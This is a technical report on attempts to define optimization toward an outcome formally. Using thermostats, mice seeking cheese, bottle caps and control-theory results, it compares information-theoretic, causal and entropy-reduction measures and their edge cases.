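# Formal definitions of optimization toward an outcome and their edge cases

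## What a definition of optimization has to do

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room cools and off when it warms, which keeps the temperature near 20 degrees in both January and May. People say the thermostat optimizes for 20 degrees, and they talk the same way about a mouse that finds cheese or a program that wins at chess. In mathematics, optimizing means, more narrowly, finding the input that gives a function its largest or smallest value. The broader use covers any process that steers the world toward some outcomes rather than others, even if nobody has written down a function for it to maximize.

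Researchers do not yet have a generally accepted formal definition of this broader use. Dovetail, a research group that works on the mathematical theory of agents, acknowledges this in its wiki. Its *Defining optimization* says that people tend to feel they "know it when they see it" but have had trouble defining it, and its *Optimization* says that people disagree about the intuitive idea as well as the formal one. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan hoped for a definition that one could check against a program's source code without running the program, because he worried that people might build an optimizing AI system without noticing. In a later review of the essay, he wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had produced one.

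Optimization is hard to define partly because a sentence like "the thermostat optimizes for 20 degrees" implies that the thermostat optimizes at all, names its target, and leaves open how strongly it optimizes. Turning the dial to 18 changes only the target, and fitting a weaker heater changes only the strength. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar distinction between inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring which goal a system pursues from its behaviour, and its own aim of measuring to what extent a system pursues a goal.

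A measure of optimization strength doesn't necessarily determine whether a system optimizes. A commenter on the 2023 essay *Towards Measures of Optimisation* compared this to length. Every object has a length, and where there is no object the length is zero, but "a thing that has length" would be a poor definition of an object. A measure can be turned into a yes-or-no test by choosing a cut-off, but the choice of cut-off has to be justified separately.

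### Notation

Most of the candidate definitions fit into one frame. A system faces a *situation*, S, the state of its surroundings before it acts, and then takes an action, D. The system's *policy*, P(D | S), gives the probability of each action in each situation. Situation and action together lead to an *outcome*, the final state of the world or of the part under study. The *target* is the outcome, or set of outcomes, toward which someone claims the system optimizes. T = 1 if the system reached the target and T = 0 if not. The letters come from MacDermott and colleagues' example of a mouse and a piece of cheese.

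Two probability distributions over outcomes recur. The *achieved distribution* gives the probability of each outcome when the system acts as it does. The *default distribution* gives the probability of each outcome if the system were absent, idle or acting at random. *Optimisation Measures*, a sequel to the essay just mentioned, writes p for the default distribution and pₐ for the distribution that results from an action a.

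The default chance of an outcome can depend on whether the agent is taken to be "absent, idle or acting at random". An absent mouse gets no cheese, so the default chance of T = 1 is zero, but if the mouse picks a direction by coin flip, the chance is one half. The coin flip is the more natural baseline for the mice below, but in less simple settings there may be no natural one. Another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought that finding the right default was nearly the whole problem, since it amounts to knowing in advance which outcomes are hard to bring about.

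A definition of optimization must also say which outcomes count as better. A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from worst to best, with ties allowed. It must be able to compare any two outcomes and be transitive, meaning that if B ranks above A and C above B, then C ranks above A. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) requires only such an ordering and a way to measure the size of a set of outcomes. The ordering need not reflect anyone's preferences. Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* gives the example of a ball rolling downhill, where lower positions can be ranked as better even though the ball has no preferences.

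An ordering of outcomes doesn't specify how much better one is than another. Suppose five outcomes rank A < B < C < D < E, and a system must choose between a gamble with a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and one with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. This example comes from the same discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. The ordering alone doesn't determine which gamble is better. That requires a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number so that the gambles' averages can be compared. With the evenly spaced numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, the gambles tie at 2.4 (own calculation, not from a cited source). Starting from these numbers, raising the value of E would make the second gamble better, while lowering the value of A would make the first better.

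Utilities have no fixed zero or unit. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, does not change any choice between gambles. Assigning +1 to cheese and −1 to no cheese therefore represents the same preferences as assigning 1 and 0, and a sound measure of optimization should presumably give the same result for both.

### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

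Several of the definitions borrow quantities from information theory. All three can be explained with coins, in bits, which means with logarithms to base 2. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, in which one bit comes to about 0.69.)

*Entropy* is the average uncertainty about a variable:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads 80% of the time has an entropy of about 0.72 bits, because its flips are easier to predict. A coin with two heads has zero entropy, and so does a coin with two tails, because entropy depends only on the probabilities and not on which face has which probability.

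*Mutual information* is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. If you toss a fair coin and place a second coin beside it with the same face up, the second coin carries 1 bit of information about the first. It also carries 1 bit if you place it with the opposite face up, since anyone who knows the rule can work out the result of the toss. If you toss the two coins separately, their mutual information is zero. Mutual information never exceeds the entropy of either variable, so it is also zero if either coin has two heads, because such a coin has zero entropy.

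*Use-dependent Biases as Optimal Action under Information Bottleneck* (2024), a study of motor control, describes I(S; D), the mutual information between situation and action, as how finely a person tunes actions to the current state. Someone who makes the same movement in every state needs no information about the state.

*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) is a measure of how far one probability distribution, q, lies from another, p:

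D_KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) log₂ [q(x) / p(x)]

The KL divergence of q from p is the average evidence per observation, when q is the truth, in favour of q and against p. If q is the bent coin and p is the fair coin, each toss yields an average of about 0.28 bits of evidence that the coin is bent. If the roles are swapped, the figure is about 0.32 bits, so the measure is not symmetric. The divergence of a two-headed coin from a fair coin is 1 bit, but the divergence of a fair coin from a two-headed one is infinite, because a single tail rules out two heads. *Optimisation Measures* uses the KL divergence between default and achieved distributions to measure "disturbance", meaning how much an action changes the world, whether or not the change is welcome.

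### The test cases

In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse starts at the centre of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse sees which side the cheese is on, then moves left or right. It gets the cheese (T = 1) if it moves to that side. Varying the mouse's behaviour and its environment gives six cases.

| Case | Where the cheese lies | How the mouse moves | Chance that T = 1 |
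|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking mouse | left or right, even odds | always toward the cheese | 1 |
| Avoiding mouse | left or right, even odds | always away from the cheese | 0 |
| Random mouse | left or right, even odds | by coin flip | 0.5 |
| 80% mouse | left or right, even odds | toward the cheese 80% of the time | 0.8 |
| Fixed-cheese mouse | always right | always right | 1 |
| Black-hole mouse | left or right, out of reach | either way, into the same black hole | 0 |

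Each row describes a general pattern of behavior, not a single run. The random mouse gets the cheese half the time, and on those runs it looks just like the seeking mouse.

No one disputes that the seeking mouse optimizes for getting the cheese. The random mouse does not, and the 80% mouse does so to a lesser degree than the seeking mouse. The avoiding mouse is harder to score with respect to cheese, because it controls the outcome as completely as the seeking mouse does but clearly optimizes for going without cheese. MacDermott and colleagues mention two options. One is to give it the same score as the seeking mouse, on the grounds that always failing is no more likely to happen by accident than always succeeding. The other is to give it a negative score.

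Opinions about the fixed-cheese mouse will depend on what people imagine inside it. It may be an animal that smells the cheese on the right and would have turned left had the cheese been there, or it may equally be a clockwork toy that can only turn right. Since the cheese is always on the right, both would behave the same way. Some people will say the mouse optimizes for the cheese because it moves and gets the cheese every time, and others will withhold judgement until somebody moves the cheese.

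Few people would say that the black-hole mouse optimizes for ending up in the black hole, since it ends up there whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues require that any measure not count a system as goal-directed toward something it cannot affect. People could still disagree about what the mouse is trying to do, because the example doesn't specify how it moves. If it always sets off toward the side where the cheese lies, it behaves exactly like the seeking mouse until it disappears, and one might well say that it is trying for the cheese and failing.

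The remaining cases contain nothing that makes decisions. For example, a rock lies in a field and stays there. Hardly anyone would call this optimization, although one can always invent a goal that the rock achieves perfectly, such as lying in that field.

A ball set down anywhere on the slopes of a valley rolls to the bottom. People disagree about whether this is optimization. The ball reaches the same place from many starting points, which resembles what the thermostat does, but the process seems too simple to call optimization. Dovetail counts such systems as optimizing, though it is mostly interested in agents, which in some sense try to bring about their results.

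The final example is a bottle cap, which keeps in water that would otherwise sooner or later evaporate or spill. Filan, who credits the example to Abram Demski, denies that the cap optimizes for keeping the water inside, because it is a rigid object that some optimizer designed for that purpose. Most readers seem to share the intuition, though they give different reasons. One commenter on his essay imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, trying to stay on the bottle, and suggested that it differs from an ordinary cap because it would stay on in a much wider range of hostile circumstances.

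### Two kinds of certainty

The seeking mouse always gets the cheese, and the black-hole mouse always ends in the black hole. If we take the black hole as the second mouse's target, then T = 1 with certainty in both cases, and a list of results would not distinguish them. The seeking mouse *secures* its outcome, because it would have gone hungry had it moved the other way. The black-hole mouse would end in the black hole under every policy open to it, so its outcome is *inevitable*.

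To tell the two apart, we have to consider actions the system did not take. We hold the situation fixed, change the action, and see whether T changes. It does for the seeking mouse but not for the black-hole mouse. The fixed-cheese mouse also passes this test, because it would have missed the cheese if it had stepped left. But the test doesn't show whether the mouse would have followed the cheese to the other side. To find that out, we have to change the situation and keep the policy the same. An action can therefore secure an outcome even if it does not depend on the system's surroundings.

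A rock or a bottle cap has no second action to try, so applying the test to it requires choosing a default to compare it with. The cap makes a difference to the water whether the default is no cap or a cap with a hole in it. One could compare the rock with a rock that rolls away, but it is not clear why anyone should. For systems like these, whether an outcome counts as secured or inevitable therefore depends on the choice of default.

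The two categories are also less cleanly separated than the mice example suggests. Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a thought experiment from the philosophy of moral responsibility. In the original, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so, unaware that a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot him if she had decided not to. Many people hold her responsible even though she could not have avoided shooting him. In Filan's version, a competent player of the board game Go thinks through his moves and picks the ones that make winning more likely. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he starts to play badly or dies. Removing the player would raise his side's chance of winning. It still seems right to say that he is optimizing to win, and clearly wrong to say that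 he is optimizing to lose.

A commenter disputed this, arguing that if the player's goal is for his side to win, then not handing the game to Shin is a shortcoming relative to that goal, and his effort may serve a different goal, such as winning by himself or having fun. This is plausible for a player who knows that Shin is there, but much less so for Filan's player, who does not. The commenter grants that his view has difficulty with agents who are mistaken about their situation. He suggests judging them by the probabilities they themselves assign, which requires some way of finding out those probabilities.

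## Correlation and mutual information

One way to make "the thermostat optimizes for 20 degrees" precise is to look for a statistical link between the thermostat's actions and its surroundings. The heater runs a lot on cold days and very little on mild ones, so anyone who knows the weather can tell roughly what the heater is doing. A rock does the same thing in any weather. Reaching the same result in different surroundings usually takes different actions, which suggests that an optimizer is a system whose actions carry information about its situation.

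Another possible version defines optimizing as whatever raises the mutual information between a goal and the world. Learning raises the mutual information between beliefs and the world by making beliefs depend on the world. Optimizing looks like the reverse, because it makes the world depend on a goal. For example, if someone turns a thermostat from 20 to 18, the room cools to match.

Both versions have several advantages. Anyone with enough records of a system's behaviour can estimate the quantities without examining its internals, and neither version needs a utility function. A theorem in control theory also compares a system that sees its surroundings with one that acts blindly. The mutual information between situation and action limits how much further the first can narrow the range of outcomes.

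"Correlation" loosely means any statistical link, but the correlation coefficient measures only how closely two numerical variables follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose X is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and Y is X squared. The correlation is zero, although X completely determines Y and the mutual information is 1 bit. Mutual information is zero only when two variables are independent, so it detects links that the coefficient misses. However, it has no sign, and it doesn't measure how close an estimate of one variable from the other would be. If a whole number from 1 to 10 is chosen with equal probability, learning whether it is odd yields 1 bit, and so does learning whether it is above 5, but the second fact is much more useful for estimating the number's size.

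### Directive correlation

Biologists and philosophers analyzed this idea in terms of cause and effect before anyone computed it in bits. In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff called the fit between action and circumstances "directive correlation". Roughly, a response and a circumstance are directively correlated with respect to a goal if some earlier event influences both, and if a different earlier event would have changed both so that together they still brought about the goal. For the seeking mouse, the earlier event is someone putting down the cheese, which determines where the food is and, because the mouse sees it, which way the mouse goes. If the person had put the cheese on the other side, the mouse would have turned the other way and still eaten.

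Because this definition names the goal, the avoiding mouse's moves are directively correlated with the cheese's position with respect to going hungry, but not with respect to eating. The definition also depends on what would have happened, not on how often things did happen, so it can distinguish between two possible versions of the fixed-cheese mouse. An animal that smells the cheese meets the definition, and a clockwork toy that can only turn right does not. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow made a similar distinction in 1943. They held that reaching a goal takes "signals from the goal" at some point to direct the behaviour, and contrasted this with a machine set in advance to run into a light, with no such signals to correct its course.

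The philosopher Ernest Nagel approved of Sommerhoff's aim. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, reports that Nagel wanted an account that would cover people, organisms without intentions, and machines. Nagel's own account required a goal-directed system to be able to reach its goal by different routes and from different starting points, and to compensate for disturbances along the way. His standard example was the body's regulation of the water content of blood, which stays near 90% because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it.

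A marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom from any side and after any push, but Nagel did not want to count it as goal-directed. Following Sommerhoff, he added a condition he called "orthogonality", which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. It requires the variables governing the system to be independent, meaning that any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. The idea seems to be that a fit between action and circumstances is impressive only if the two could have failed to fit. Nagel's example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates a steam engine's speed. If someone unhitches the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the link between them comes from how the machine is built and not from a law of nature alone.

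In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tested several readings of the condition and found that none works. If the forces that push a system off course must be independent of those that bring it back, nearly every goal-directed system fails the condition, because in a working system the restoring forces balance the deflecting ones. Nagel later allowed for balance that the system itself brings about. But the marble then counts as goal-directed again, because it loses its restoring force if someone smashes the bowl, just as the engine does when it loses its governor.

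Bedau concluded that the marble is not goal-directed because its return to the bottom benefits nobody. By this criterion, the same marble and bowl would be part of a goal-directed system if they served as an animal's organ of balance, even if the marble moved in the same way. This would be a problem for statistical definitions in general, because no record of motions and surroundings includes the benefit. But benefit may not be necessary. A thermostat that keeps an abandoned house at 20 degrees helps no one, and most people would still say that it controls the temperature.

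Israel Scheffler raised a different objection in 1963. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, presents it as a problem for any account that identifies goals from a record of successes. Suppose a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and no mouse comes out. The cat seems to be after a mouse, but there may be no success on record. If the account drops the requirement of success, it no longer determines which goal the cat has, because the crouching is consistent with wanting a mouse or wanting a bird. The account could add that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared, but Tugby argues that the obvious ways of building such conditionals into a definition either meet counterexamples or become vacuous.

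The black-hole mouse that always sets off toward the cheese is in the same position as the cat. It never eats, so it scores zero on any measure that requires the result to vary. It can get the maximum score on a measure based only on how its moves depend on the cheese, but that measure no longer identifies the goal.

### Four quantities in bits

Replacing "fit" with mutual information requires choosing which two variables to compare. Three of the candidates use the situation S, the action D and the target variable T. The scores in this section for the mice and other small cases were calculated for this report from the definitions.

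| Case | I(D; T) | I(D; T), given S | I(S; D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking mouse | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoiding mouse | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Random mouse | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 80% mouse | 0 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Fixed-cheese mouse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Black-hole mouse | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1, depending on how it moves |

**Action and target, I(D; T).** In all six cases, the action carries no information about whether the target is reached. The seeking mouse always eats and the avoiding mouse never does, so there is nothing left to learn about T. The random mouse eats half the time whichever way it goes, and the 80% mouse eats 80% of the time whichever way it goes. Success depends on whether the direction matches the cheese's location, which can't be determined from the direction alone.

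I(D; T) can be positive, but it can then score a mouse that moves at random above one that seeks the cheese. Suppose the cheese lies on the left 90% of the time. A mouse that moves by coin flip eats after 90% of its left moves and 10% of its right moves, so its I(D; T) is 0.53 bits. The seeking mouse eats every time, so its I(D; T) is zero.

**Action and target given the situation, I(D; T | S).** This quantity compares moves only with other moves made while the cheese was on the same side, where the direction of the move determines whether the mouse eats. It measures how erratic the mouse is, so it ranks the mice in the wrong order, with the seeking mouse at 0, the 80% mouse at 0.72 and the random mouse at 1. Because T and S together determine D, the quantity reduces to H(D | S), the uncertainty about the mouse's move that remains for someone who can see the cheese. The seeking mouse scores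 0 because its moves don't vary once the cheese's side is known.

**Situation and action, I(S; D).** The seeking mouse scores 1 bit, the 80% mouse 0.28 and the random mouse 0, which is the ranking we want. In all three cases the mouse goes left as often as right overall, so its moves have 1 bit of entropy. I(S; D) and I(D; T | S) must therefore add up to 1 bit, so they rank the mice in opposite orders.

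However, the avoiding mouse also scores 1 bit, and a mouse that moves toward the cheese 20% of the time scores the same 0.28 bits as one that does so 80% of the time. The fixed-cheese mouse scores zero despite eating every time, because its situation never changes. Among the other test cases, the rock and the bottle cap score zero. A ball that is equally likely to start on the left or right slope of a valley, and rolls right from the left slope and left from the right, scores 1 bit like the seeking mouse. People who count the ball as an optimizer will accept that result, but they may object that a thermometer can score higher than a thermostat. If the heater is either on or off, its state at any moment carries at most 1 bit about the temperature, while the thermometer's column can carry several bits and has almost no effect on the room.

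The last candidate is the mutual information between goal and outcome, I(G; O), which requires a system that can take different goals. Someone draws a goal G at random, gives it to the system and records the outcome O. Suppose taxi passengers ask for an airport, a station or a harbour equally often. If the taxi always goes where the passenger asks, I(G; O) is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. It is also 1.58 bits if the taxi takes airport passengers to the station, station passengers to the harbour and harbour passengers to the airport. No passenger arrives where they asked to go, but the request still determines the destination. If the taxi takes everyone to the airport, I(G; O) is zero, even though a third of the passengers asked to go there.

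In one sense, 1.58 bits is the right score for the contrary taxi. A regular passenger who had worked out the rule could get to the airport by asking for the harbour. I(G; O) measures how well someone who knows the system can steer it by choosing what to tell it, and such a person can steer the contrary taxi as well as the obedient one. But this measures the passenger's control over the taxi, while the original question was whether the taxi brings about the goals it receives.

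### Certainty, sign and common causes

One general cause of these failures is that the mutual information between two variables cannot exceed the entropy of either. A variable with a constant value, like the result of flipping the two-headed coin, therefore has zero mutual information with any other variable. T has zero entropy for a mouse that always eats and for one that never eats, so replacing the action with another variable will not help. As a mouse improves from eating half the time to 80% and then 99%, the entropy of T, and so the upper limit on mutual information, falls from 1 bit to 0.72 and then 0.08. For the same reason, mutual information with the outcome cannot be used to distinguish the seeking mouse, which secures its result, from the black-hole mouse, whose result is inevitable.

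Mutual information doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones, just as it didn't distinguish a second coin lying the same way up as the first from one lying the opposite way. If we swap the labels "eats" and "goes hungry", every quantity in the table stays the same. The correlation coefficient can distinguish them here because it has a sign. With left as −1 and right as +1, the correlation between the cheese's side and the mouse's move is 1 for the seeking mouse, 0.6 for the 80% mouse, 0 for the random mouse and −1 for the avoiding mouse, which is the order most people would choose. But the sign means what we want only because we built the target into the numbers by giving "cheese on the left" and "mouse goes left" the same value. The three taxi destinations have no natural order, so there is no obvious way to number them. For the fixed-cheese mouse, the coefficient is undefined because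 the formula divides by the spread of each variable and both spreads are zero.

Statistical links can also arise without any steering by the system. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin to decide where the cheese goes and tilts the floor toward the same side. A sleeping mouse slides to the cheese and eats every time. Its I(S; D) is 1 bit, as high as the seeking mouse's, but only because the experimenter tilted the floor. Goals and outcomes can be correlated in the same way. If a caretaker sets a dummy thermostat dial in an unheated room to match the weather forecast each morning, the room's temperature will roughly match the dial.

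### Friedman's thermostat

A thermostat acts continuously, and if it works well, its effect on the inside temperature does not show up as a correlation. Economists call this problem Friedman's thermostat, after Milton Friedman. *Milton Friedman's Thermostat Analogy* (2019), a blog post that relays the economist Nick Rowe's version, describes a house with a good thermostat. The house burns more fuel when it is colder outside, so fuel use and outside temperature are negatively correlated. The inside temperature hardly varies, so it correlates with neither. Someone who saw only the figures might conclude that fuel has no effect on the inside temperature. *Control and Correlation* (Slime Mold Time Mold, 2022) makes the same point about a house with both a furnace and air conditioning.

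Economists care because a central bank or a government may be the thermostat. Peston (1972), in *The Correlation between Targets and Instruments*, credits Kareken and Solow with an early statement of the point, which they aimed at Friedman: a perfectly successful monetary policy would show no correlation between changes in money and economic activity. Peston worked the argument out in a small model. Let Z be national output and U government spending, both as deviations from their averages, and let e be a random shock that nobody can foresee:

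Z_t = aZ_{t−1} + U_{t−1} + ce_{t−1} + e_t

The government cannot offset the new shock e_t. Its best policy is to set U_{t−1} = −aZ_{t−1} − ce_{t−1}, which cancels everything else and leaves Z_t = e_t. Since the new shock is independent of everything before it, the correlation between spending and the output it affects is exactly zero. Less skilful policies can give a positive or negative correlation, and Peston shows that either sign can come from a policy that steadies the economy or from one that makes it more volatile than no policy at all. A government that never changes its spending also gets a correlation of zero. In the simplest version of the model, where shocks don't carry over into the next period, the size of the correlation is related to how steady output is, but Peston notes that this doesn't hold for more complicated versions.

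Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, argues that control systems routinely produce such zeros. This conflicts with "faithfulness", an assumption often made by methods that infer causes from observational data, which he sums up as "no causation without correlation". The usual defence of the assumption is that two causal paths would have to cancel exactly to leave no correlation, which almost never happens by chance. But a control system holds a variable steady by removing its dependence on whatever disturbs it, so the correlation vanishes because the system works, and remains absent when the parameters change.

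His simplest example is a controller with output u, a controlled variable y, a reference value r (the setting on the dial) and a disturbance w:

rate of change of u = k(r − y)

y = u + w

Kennaway fixed r at 0 and k at 100, and let the disturbance vary randomly on a timescale of about a second, far slower than the controller's response time of about a hundredth of a second. In a simulated run of 1,000 seconds, the controlled variable y had a correlation of 0.002 with the output and 0.043 with the disturbance. Kennaway treats values below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero. The output and the disturbance therefore show no correlation with y, although both act on it directly, but they had a correlation of −0.999 with each other, although they are connected only through y.

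The correlation between u and y is zero even if y is not perfectly constant. When r is 0, the first equation makes y proportional to the rate of change of u. Kennaway proves that, under mild conditions, a bounded quantity has zero correlation with its own rate of change in the long run. The product of the two, integrated over the run, equals half the difference between the squares of the quantity's final and initial values. That difference stays bounded however long the run lasts, so the average product goes to zero.

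If a steady force pushes on a ball in a bowl, the ball comes to rest off centre, at a distance proportional to the force, so its position correlates with the disturbance. The controller instead brings its error back to zero under any steady disturbance. This statistical difference distinguishes the thermostat from the ball, which Nagel's conditions failed to do. An object that is nailed down is like the ball in this respect. Kennaway compares it to a ball in a much stiffer bowl. It moves far less, but its movements are still proportional to the force, and correlation does not depend on their size.

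Mutual information can detect some relationships that correlation misses. Kennaway gives the example of a capacitor, in which the current is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage. If the voltage follows a sine wave, its correlation with the current is zero, but a plot of one against the other traces an ellipse, and mutual information would detect the relationship. If the voltage varies randomly and both are measured at intervals too long for one reading to help predict the next, the mutual information disappears too. The physical relationship is unchanged, but only more frequent measurements would reveal it.

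### Intervening and conditioning

One remedy is to intervene on a variable instead of only observing it. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) pairs the usual correlation coefficient with a causation coefficient, and builds a small model from fair coins in which the correlation is 0 and the causation coefficient is ½. With a thermostat, an experimenter can easily disconnect the heater from the sensor and switch it on and off by coin flip, and the room will warm and cool with it. Interventions also expose common causes. If the experimenter moves the cheese without tilting the floor, the sleeping mouse no longer slides toward it, and if the caretaker turns the dummy dial at random, the room's temperature does not respond.

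If someone opens a window in January, a working thermostat can keep the room at 20 degrees, so the disturbance has no visible effect on the temperature. Kennaway points out that in some control systems, this lack of correlation between a value the experimenter imposes and the variable that ought to respond suggests a causal connection. That inference requires already knowing the default, that an open window would normally cool the room, which the data from the working thermostat don't contain.

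For the mice, we have to intervene on the move and also hold the cheese in place, as in the earlier test for inevitable outcomes. If the cheese is instead equally likely to be on either side, a mouse turned left or right by coin flip eats half the time in both directions, and I(D; T) is zero again. With the cheese fixed, the direction decides the result, and every mouse scores 1 bit except the black-hole mouse, which scores 0. The seeking, avoiding and random mice all score the same because turning a mouse by hand overrides its policy, so the experiment measures only what the environment allows.

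One quantity of this kind is "empowerment", which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005 as the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and what it observes afterwards. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car, which has more empowerment with a full tank than with an empty one because it can reach more places. Empowerment doesn't depend on where anyone actually drives the car.

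Abel and colleagues pair empowerment with "plasticity", the degree to which observations shape an agent's actions. (Nagel used the same word for reaching a goal by different routes.) They measure both with a form of *directed information*, which adds up, step by step, what one sequence so far tells about the next item of another, over and above what that other sequence's own past already tells:

I(X₁:ₙ → Y₁:ₙ) = Σᵢ I(X₁:ᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁:ᵢ₋₁)

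Ordinary mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot separate the world's influence on the agent from the agent's influence on the world. Directed information splits mutual information into one part for each direction. A generalized version also conditions on events before the period under study to remove common causes. If an early signal fixes both a later action and a later observation, the correlation between them no longer counts as influence.

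Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. The seeking mouse and the avoiding mouse both qualify, because each one's moves depend on the cheese and its meals depend on its moves. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish the mouse that optimizes for cheese from the one that avoids it. That is acceptable for a definition of agency, because an animal that avoids cheese is as much an agent as one that likes it.

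Conditioning without intervening tends to leave only variation that comes from mistakes. In a version of Friedman's thermostat in Washington Monthly, a driver presses the gas pedal harder on hills to keep a steady speed. If the driver does this well, pedal and speed are uncorrelated. Comparing only moments on equally steep hills can't reveal the pedal's effect if the driver is perfect, because the pedal is pressed equally hard each time. With a less than perfect driver, the comparison picks up the driver's errors of judgement. The 80% mouse scores 0.72 on I(D; T | S) for much the same reason, since the measure depends entirely on moves that the mouse's view of the cheese does not determine.

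### Varying the goal

Changing the goal avoids the problem of constancy. In another of Kennaway's simulations, the reference value varies randomly, independently of the disturbance. The controlled variable then has a correlation of 0.998 with the reference and −0.031 with the disturbance, which clearly shows successful control. The controller is the same as in the earlier run and only the movement of the reference has changed, but the correlation between output and controlled variable rises from 0.002 to 0.718.

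This works well for thermostats, whose dials show the reference value, but Kennaway notes that in a living organism the reference value is somewhere inside and may be hard to discover. The approach also misses some failures. If a thermostat always keeps the room 5 degrees warmer than the dial setting, the setting and the room temperature are still perfectly correlated, because adding a constant to a variable doesn't change its correlations. Mutual information is still at its maximum for the contrary taxi.

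For goals that come with utilities there is a neater version. Describe the outcome by a list of numbers x₁, x₂, …, and the goal by a list of weights u₁, u₂, …, so that utility is the sum of the products uᵢxᵢ. Draw the weights at random, each with an average of zero. Expected utility is then

E[Σ uᵢxᵢ] = Σ Cov(uᵢ, xᵢ)

where Cov is the covariance, which is the correlation before dividing by the two spreads. So under these assumptions, maximizing expected utility is the same thing as maximizing a statistical link between goal and world, and the link has a sign. Suppose a coin decides whether a mouse is to want cheese (u = 1) or to want none (u = −1), and let x be 1 if it gets cheese and −1 if not. A mouse that does what the coin demands scores 1, one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.6, and one that always does the opposite scores −1.

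This measure requires us to say in advance which outcomes are good under each goal, which the purely statistical definitions were meant to avoid. MacDermott and colleagues have to do the same when they measure how well a stated utility function predicts a system's behaviour. Drawing the goal at random also changes the question from whether a system optimizes for a particular outcome to whether it serves the goals it receives. A mouse that goes for the cheese however the coin lands scores 0, which is the right answer to the second question. To find out whether the mouse optimizes for cheese, we would have to fix that goal, but outcomes can't correlate with a goal that never varies.

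## Narrowing the range of outcomes

In an unheated house, the temperature next Tuesday might be anywhere from 2 to 15 degrees, depending on the weather. With a thermostat set to 20, it will be close to 20. One could define optimization as this kind of entropy reduction, so that a system optimizes to the extent that it makes the final state more predictable than it would otherwise be. In *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, Daniel C similarly describes the typical picture of optimization as an agent steering a system toward certain configurations, so that an observer can predict where the system will end up despite being very unsure where it started.

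"Otherwise" can refer to two different comparisons. The first compares the outcome O with the starting situation S, which gives an entropy reduction of H(S) − H(O). The second subtracts the entropy of the achieved distribution from that of the default distribution. A ball placed at random in a valley scores well on the first comparison, because its resting place is more predictable than its starting point. A rock scores zero because it stays where it began, and a bottle cap scores zero because the water starts in the bottle and stays there. On the second comparison, the cap scores above zero if the default is an open bottle, which may or may not still hold water a month later.

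For the mice, the second comparison is more natural. The default here is a mouse that moves by coin flip (own calculation, in bits).

| Case | Entropy of T by default | Entropy of T achieved | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking mouse | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoiding mouse | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Random mouse | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 80% mouse | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Fixed-cheese mouse | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Black-hole mouse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

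Unlike mutual information with T, entropy reduction distinguishes the seeking mouse from the black-hole mouse. It also gives the fixed-cheese mouse the maximum score because that mouse eats every time. The avoiding mouse still scores the same as the seeking mouse.

The scores depend on what we record as the outcome. If we record only where the mouse ends up and not whether it eats, the seeking mouse ends up on the left or right equally often, just like the random mouse, and its score drops to zero. So although the definition includes no target, choosing the outcome variable supplies part of one. The scores also depend on the default. If the default is no mouse at all, T = 0 for certain, and the 80% mouse scores −0.72 bits because it makes whether the cheese gets eaten less predictable.

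### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a limit on how much entropy a controller can remove. They first stated it in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000) and gave another proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004). The theorem compares the starting state with the outcome:

H(S) − H(O) ≤ ΔH_blind + I(S; D)

The left side is the entropy that the controller removes. I(S; D) is the mutual information between the starting state and the controller's action. ΔH_blind is the most entropy that any blind controller, one whose action does not depend on the state, could remove with the same set of actions. (Control theorists call blind control "open-loop" and sighted control "closed-loop".) A blind controller may choose its action at random, but Touchette and Lloyd show that this never removes more entropy than always taking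 the best single action.

The proof sorts the runs by the action the controller took. Consider only the runs with a particular action d. Within that group, the starting state has its own distribution, which is often narrower than the original one because the controller chose d after looking. The controller also behaves, within that group, exactly like a blind controller that always takes d. It therefore can't remove more entropy than the best blind controller could:

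H(S | d) − H(O | d) ≤ ΔH_blind

Averaging over the actions gives the same inequality with D in place of d. Knowing the action never increases the average uncertainty about the outcome, so H(O) is at least H(O | D), and

H(O) ≥ H(S | D) − ΔH_blind

Subtracting both sides from H(S) gives the theorem, because H(S) − H(S | D) is the mutual information.

One bit of information adds at most one bit of entropy reduction to ΔH_blind, but only if ΔH_blind is the best blind result over all possible starting distributions, not just the one the controller actually faces. The proof requires this broader definition because each group of runs has a different starting distribution.

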